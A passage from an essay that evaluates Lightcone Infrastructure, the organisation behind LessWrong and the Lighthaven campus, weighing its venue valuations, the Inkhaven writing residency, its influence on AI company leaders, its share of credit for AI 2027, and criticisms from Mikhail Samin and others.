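The ratio could be too high or too low. In *The Lighthaven campus is open for bookings*, Lightcone told clients that it might charge more than the listed price if their alternatives were much more expensive. A client who knows this has a reason to understate what the venue is worth. Habryka also says many organisers raised their valuations after the event, when the price was already settled. Lighthaven also hosts some events at a discount or for free, which creates value that a multiple of revenue doesn't include.

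But the ratio comes only from organisations that already had a relationship with Lightcone, and Habryka assumes it holds for every event. Groups that know the team and like the campus probably value it more than other clients do. If so, applying their ratio to every event overstates the value of the campus.

The anonymous commenter who had questioned Lightcone's salaries asked why Lightcone left half the gain to its clients when it was close to bankruptcy. The clients would lose all of that gain if Lighthaven closed. By Habryka's numbers, a price of about 1.75*c* would have covered the campus's costs in 2025 and still left clients half their present gain. If clients refused to pay that much, their stated valuations were probably too high. But many clients are charities, and a donor who would gladly fund those charities loses little by paying part of their rent.

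That reasoning works only if the clients' events are worth funding. The formula counts what a client would pay regardless of the event's effects, so a rich client whose event did harm would still raise Lighthaven's estimated value. In *Reasons against donating to Lightcone Infrastructure*, Mikhail Samin argues that Lightcone's resources can be used in ways the community wouldn't endorse, though Habryka says many of the post's claims are false.

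### Have the meetings changed anything?

Guests enjoy the campus. Through late 2024, guests at conferences that asked about the venue rated it 9.4 out of 10 on average. The average was 9.1 at the 2025 LessOnline, Lightcone's annual conference for bloggers, which drew more than 600 people and made a profit of $50,000 to $100,000. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote of LessOnline that he would remember the unending conversation across the grounds more than any of the sessions. This suggests that the nooks work as Habryka intended. It is weaker evidence that the campus helps research, since people can enjoy conversations that contribute nothing to it.

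Lighthaven also led to at least one event that might not otherwise exist. Austin Chen, a co-founder of the prediction-market company Manifold, says he thought of Manifest, a festival for forecasters, while wandering the campus during a meetup. Lightcone then helped his inexperienced team with the layout, catering and security.

Habryka guesses that about 1% of the thousand most important conversations in the Bay Area in the past year, or ten conversations, took place at Lighthaven events. Nobody can check this number. Many of the people involved live nearby and might have talked anyway, so only the conversations that the campus caused or improved should count toward its effect.

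Inkhaven's results are easier to count. In November 2025, 41 writers came to Lighthaven for a month and committed to publishing a blog post every day. They wrote about 212 of the 748 posts on LessWrong that month. Their posts averaged 50 karma, the site's score from readers' votes, while the others averaged 27.8. They also wrote 11 of the month's 20 highest-scoring posts. Habryka concluded that an Inkhaven post was about twice as likely as another post to reach the top 20, but by his figures it was about three times as likely.

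The programme was cheap. Residents paid $2,000 to $4,000 each, about half of them with financial help, and sponsors added around $75,000. Habryka puts the net cost at about $50,000, mostly rent that Lightcone could have earned from other clients. That is less than $250 per LessWrong post.

The comparison of scores is biased in Inkhaven's favor, though. If all 41 residents kept to the daily schedule, they wrote about 1,230 posts, and only about a sixth of those appeared on LessWrong. The writers may well have posted their best work there and left the rest on their own blogs. Lightcone had also brought together people who already wrote well. A fairer test would compare the same writers' scores before, during and after their stay.

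Karma also comes from the community that Lightcone serves, and residents could vote for one another's posts. A high score shows that LessWrong's regular readers liked a post, which matters for a site that needs good writing. One reader said the posts had become broader and more inspired than in September, and that the interesting discussion had moved from short informal posts back to full ones. But many of the residents' posts had nothing to do with AI, and karma doesn't measure whether any of them helped a researcher or changed a decision.

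In 2024, Habryka set a harder test: Lighthaven's impact should be measured in large part by better research and writing, on LessWrong and elsewhere. He wrote that it would take another two to three years to tell, which puts the answer between November 2026 and November 2027. In December 2025, a month after Inkhaven, he said the year had brought little evidence of a new kind that LessWrong was producing intellectual progress, and he doubted it would convince anyone who hadn't been convinced by the previous decade.

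## Has Lightcone's influence been good, and how much of it is Lightcone's?

Habryka expects most of LessWrong's effect to come from a few powerful people who learn something important there. Surveys of researchers and ratings of the campus measure little of this influence. The influence could also be harmful, because some of these people run the companies building the technology that LessWrong's writers warn about.

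### What did the heads of AI companies take from LessWrong?

In both appeals, Habryka wrote that LessWrong's ideas had heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. His five were OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI, and he gave this evidence:

| Company | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Co-founder Shane Legg posted on the early site and credits Yudkowsky for his work on artificial general intelligence (AGI). Demis Hassabis has often referred to LessWrong ideas. |
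| OpenAI | The ideas influenced the founding team. Co-founder Ilya Sutskever attended a Center for Applied Rationality workshop in 2015. |
| xAI | Elon Musk has read some of LessWrong. *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that drew heavily on the site's ideas, also influenced him. |
| Anthropic | Much of the leadership reads or writes on LessWrong. |

He offered nothing about Meta.

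Most of this influence predates Lightcone. Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and Bostrom's book came out in 2014, while Habryka's team relaunched the site in late 2017. Only the Anthropic entry clearly concerns the site under Lightcone. The others are better evidence of what Yudkowsky and his early readers achieved than of what Lightcone would do with new money.

The table also mainly shows that these people encountered the ideas. Sutskever could attend a workshop, and Musk could read some posts, without deciding anything differently as a result. Legg's case is better evidence of a changed decision, but the decision was to work on AGI. Habryka expects the choice to build AI beyond human control to be "quite bad for the world", so by his own standards this influence may have been harmful. The best reply is that someone would have built these companies anyway, and that leaders who worry about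 extinction will run them more carefully. Habryka's list doesn't test this, since it doesn't compare these leaders with any who never encountered the ideas.

His examples from government have a similar gap. Matt Clifford, who helped prepare Britain's 2023 AI safety summit, said people in China wanted to discuss much the same risks as a LessWrong post would list. But he didn't know how much of the similarity LessWrong had caused, and he mentioned that there had been much unofficial dialogue on AI safety. Dominic Cummings, a former chief adviser to the British prime minister, is a stronger example because he has described a LessWrong post's impact on the government's response to COVID, though that impact had nothing to do with AI.

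To judge whether readers make better decisions, Habryka asks whether LessWrong noticed important things early. He counts AI, cryptocurrency, COVID and prediction markets among its successes. He also ran a simulated portfolio that followed any investment advice in a comment with more than 40 karma. It gained 80% in the first year, with half the gain coming from bets against the truck maker Nikola. It then lost most of its value because he forgot about some options until they had expired.

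Habryka's list of the site's worst predictions matters more for AI risk. It includes the beliefs that neural networks were not promising, that politics could be ignored, and that people should solve alignment rather than try to delay superintelligence for a long time. Someone who joined an AI company with that last belief had a reason to build carefully but little reason to hold back. LessWrong could therefore have been right about the importance of AI, influenced all four companies, and still left the world worse off.

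### Enlarging the community or improving it?

Habryka takes this possibility seriously because he thinks the wider community has done about as much harm as good. Someone replying for Lightcone in *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*, after FTX's collapse, expressed "great doubts" about whether what they had helped build has been good for the world, but was still glad about Lightcone's own effect on the community.

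These views are compatible if Lightcone improves the community more than it enlarges it. Suppose the community does 100 units of good and 100 of harm. Making it 10% bigger would add 10 units of each, for no net gain, while reducing the harm by 10% would gain 10 units. Habryka's case depends on this kind of improvement, but the appeals' figures for visitors, posts and recruits mostly measure growth.

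Habryka's clearest estimate of an improvement is for the S-Process, Lightcone's grantmaking software, which has distributed more than $100 million. He is fairly confident that the software made this money at least 20–30% more effective, and his best guess is that it doubled the effect. Even a 20% improvement would be like adding $20 million in grants, several times what Lightcone spends in a year. But he supports the estimate only with a joke about having a proof too long for the margin.

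### How much of *AI 2027* was Lightcone's work?

*AI 2027* is a more recent case, and Lightcone's part in it is easier to identify. Daniel Kokotajlo's group, AI Futures, published this scenario of rapid AI progress in April 2025, with help from Scott Alexander. Lightcone designed and built the website.

By December, the site had about 5 million users and 10 million page views. Users had spent 745,423 hours on it, about nine minutes each, compared with four minutes for the average LessWrong visitor in 2024. Habryka guessed that about 100 million people had read or watched something about the scenario, including two videos with 9 million and 4 million views. US Vice President JD Vance also read the scenario. This is evidence that people paid attention to it, but doesn't show that any government changed a decision because of it.

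Habryka gives Lightcone about 30% of the credit for *AI 2027*, while the AI Futures team's own estimates are closer to 15%. Neither share is quite the same as counterfactual impact, because shares of credit must add up to 100%, while the losses from removing each contributor can add up to more. *AI 2027* would not exist without its writers, and it would probably have been plainer without Lightcone. If the shares do describe how much of the scenario's effect would have been lost without Lightcone, then Lightcone's work increased that effect by 43% on Habryka's figure and by 18% on the AI Futures team's.

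Habryka argues that no other team could have done as good a job, and notes that many groups have since asked Lightcone for similar websites. These requests show that people admire the design, but some groups may have asked because the scenario became famous, and that fame would have owed a lot to its content.

The difference between 15% and 30% matters when Habryka turns the scenario's reach into money. He compares it with 80,000 Hours, which spends about $15 million a year and reported 578,733 hours of engagement with its material. Since *AI 2027* had more, he reasons that anyone who thinks 80,000 Hours is worth its budget should value the scenario at $15 million or more. Lightcone's part would then be worth:

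| Lightcone's share | Value | Compared with the $2M it needed for 2026 | Compared with the $3.1M it spent beyond its income in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $4.50M | 2.3 times | 1.5 times |
| 15% | $2.25M | 1.1 times | 0.7 times |

By the writers' estimate, *AI 2027* alone would barely justify a normal year's donations and wouldn't justify those of 2025, which included a late interest payment. But donors also paid for LessWrong and other work, so *AI 2027* doesn't have to justify the full amount. The method is weak for both rows because an hour with a story about the future may do more or less good than an hour with career advice. Habryka notes that 80,000 Hours counts time spent on its own video about *AI 2027*, which suggests that it values such engagement. This also means that the two totals are not independent, and he calls the comparison a rough sanity check.

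He also estimates that buying the site's traffic through adverts would have cost $20 million, at $2 for each of 10 million page views. This is probably too high, because one click can lead to several page views. Paying $2 for each of the 5 million users would cost $10 million. Both figures are prices for attention, and would be the same if the scenario had misled every reader. Habryka says that he is measuring reach and assuming that the ideas do good, which he doesn't think is obvious.

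In December 2025 he himself thought the timelines in *AI 2027* were too short. He called its picture of the alignment problem "hilariously over-optimistic", since in one ending humanity suddenly obtains a superintelligence that shares its goals. He also thought that some of the forecasts rested on confused models too complicated for even their authors to understand. Still, he expected reality to look more like *AI 2027* than any other story he had seen, and guessed that the scenario had helped the world a lot. It may have helped readers by making them take AI more seriously, even if its dates were wrong, but it may also have misled some into expecting alignment to be solved at a late stage.

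Lightcone claims less credit for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Habryka estimates Lightcone's share at about 7%, for the website and marketing materials. He estimates about 35% for *Deciding to Win*, a report on how the Democratic Party could regain voters, because Lightcone built the website within a week and the likely alternative was an embedded PDF. The report's team said that hiring Lightcone did not mean they supported Lightcone's views. In 2024 Habryka thought Lightcone was unusually well placed to help a conservative administration with AI policy, partly because it had never associated itself much with either party. Working on the report may have weakened that position, which his 35% estimate does not take into account.

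### Could the messengers discredit the message?

Kokotajlo described how Lightcone could do harm even if its ideas are right. In a comment on the 2024 appeal, he wrote that the future might depend mostly on whether the president and other powerful people take AI risk seriously when AGI is close. That might depend on whom they associate with the warning. They may listen if they think of respected professors such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but may not if they think of "nerdy weirdos like many of us", in which case it could have been better if LessWrong had never existed.

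He and his wife donated anyway, because he had gained from the site and thought Lightcone's standards of honesty and integrity were perhaps the highest in the field. He expected any harm to come from side effects such as this association, not from bad behaviour. That is a good reason to trust Lightcone, but it doesn't make the side effects smaller.

A few months later, *AI 2027*, a scenario from this community, reached the vice president, which is some evidence against his worry. But Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, a credential that most LessWrong writers lack. Officials who dismissed the scenario because of where it came from would also be much harder to count than those who read it.

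Lighthaven's guests could add to the problem. In June 2024 the *Guardian* reported that events at the campus had given a platform to people linked to scientific racism, and Protos later put "right-wing" in its headline about the venue. Outside organisations run almost all the events and choose the speakers, which matters for judging Lightcone's responsibility. But a politician who reads the headline is unlikely to distinguish Lightcone from the organisers.

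### Samin's case against donating

Another disputed guest was Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who spoke at a conference at Lighthaven. Mikhail Samin opened a November 2025 post against Lightcone with this event, and later revised the post as *Sharing information about Lightcone Infrastructure*. He wrote that Habryka would also let AI companies use the campus, perhaps at a higher price, to recruit staff to make AI more capable. Samin said that some of his friends regretted their donations when they learned this, because they had thought they were funding a place that helps humanity survive.

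Habryka confirmed the policy but said that the high price was essential to it, perhaps three or four times Lightcone's usual cost of hosting such an event, or more. He argued that at a high enough price, the company would almost certainly lose more than it gained. A commenter replied that a company willing to pay presumably expects to benefit. This is a good objection, since a company that values an event at $500,000 has no reason to pay $600,000 for it. A better defence is that Lightcone could use the money to reduce AI risk. The trade would be worthwhile if this spending lowered the risk by more than the new recruits raised it.

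People disagreed about Lighthaven hosting Altman as a speaker. Habryka wants the campus to bring together people he thinks are causing harm. Simon Lermen, a safety researcher then staying at Lighthaven, also welcomed the visit, because Altman might be open to a little influence. Another commenter thought it was almost always a mistake to invite Altman to places where most people assume good faith.

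Samin's second complaint concerns a private conversation in which he told Habryka about another group's plans, hoping the two would cooperate. Afterwards he asked Habryka to use the information only for that purpose, and a week later Habryka refused. Samin concluded that people should be careful about what they tell Habryka. Habryka says many of the post's claims about him are false, and that Samin asked for much more than secrecy. As Habryka understood it, he would have had to promise never to use the information against the other group's interests, even in his own planning. He says that when someone asks for confidentiality after telling him something, he usually honours the request if he would have agreed to it beforehand.

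Both men agree that Habryka had promised nothing in advance, and Samin knows of no occasion when Habryka used the information against the group. They disagree about what he would have done if he had found a reason to use it. Vaniver, a long-standing user, thought such a promise had to be agreed beforehand. Another commenter, who had been in conflict with Habryka before, had found him safe to deal with, but Joern Stoehler became slightly more wary of talking in front of him. One disputed conversation is little evidence about a person's character, but a loss of trust would matter to Lightcone, which wants researchers to speak freely on its site and campus.

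Samin also asked Habryka to promise not to read users' private messages. Habryka answered that Lightcone looks at them only when a participant reports a conversation as spam, though it has no special technical safeguards to enforce this.

Samin and Habryka disagree less about spending than they seem to. Samin thinks LessWrong shouldn't cost many hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. Habryka puts the minimum at $200,000, or $300,000 with a skeleton crew, and says most of Lightcone's spending now goes to the site. Even his higher minimum is less than a fifth of the $1.7 million in donations that LessWrong and the other projects outside Lighthaven used in 2025. So Samin is right that the site could run on much less for a while. Habryka predicts that LessWrong would slowly die without steady development, and whether it would stay worth reading depends on whether he is right.

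### Does LessWrong encourage groupthink?

Czynski, who also accused LessWrong of drawing writers away from blogs, thinks its design makes discussion worse. If so, more activity on the site does more damage. On LessWrong, users with more karma have stronger votes, and authors can moderate the comments on their own posts. Czynski argues that these features protect popular opinions and drive away blunt critics, because a community that insists on civility comes to treat real dissent as rudeness.

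Seth Herd, another commenter, replied that well-informed people with opposing views do argue in depth on LessWrong, and that discussions get further when people aren't irritated with one another. He accepted that there could still be groupthink. Herd cared mainly about discussions of AI alignment and strategy, the subject that matters most to Lightcone's case. Czynski's charge is weakest there, because Czynski admitted knowing little about those discussions and thought they might be somewhat better.

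The response to Samin's post supports both sides. Habryka and others answered him at length, and Lightcone later quoted his summary in its appeal. But the post's score fell to –60 within about a day, and the site hid some of his replies because their scores were so low. Jonathan Claybrough, a board member of two AI safety groups, objected that readers needed those replies to follow the dispute. Isaac King answered that the site hides such comments on purpose. Habryka then urged others to downvote both the post and Samin's comments.

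The low score may have been fair. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where the post also scored below zero, a reader who would not recommend donating to Lightcone still found Samin's case unpersuasive. But it is a problem when the person who runs a site encourages its users to vote down criticism of himself. In a later edit, Samin says he is now banned from Lighthaven and is on a list shared with event organisers there.

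Much of the praise for Lightcone has a similar problem, because it comes from people with ties to the organisation. Zvi Mowshowitz called it his clear first choice among charities, and disclosed that he sits on the board of its former parent organisation, publishes on LessWrong and has long known everyone involved. Scott Alexander promoted the second fundraiser in *Open Thread 413* and mentioned that Lightcone helps host his blog's meetups. A donor who gave $5,000 in 2024 had two housemates on Lightcone's staff.

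In 2025 Habryka named 13 well-informed people who had donated to Lightcone or strongly recommended donating. At least four of them (Alexander, Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky and Soares) had worked on *AI 2027* or the MIRI book, and Lightcone built the websites for both. These people know the quality of Lightcone's work better than most outsiders, and several gave their own money. But they are also the people Lightcone has helped most, and people who tried LessWrong and left are unlikely to write endorsements. Eli Rose's strongly positive view of LessWrong is more independent, since Rose felt no debt to the site.
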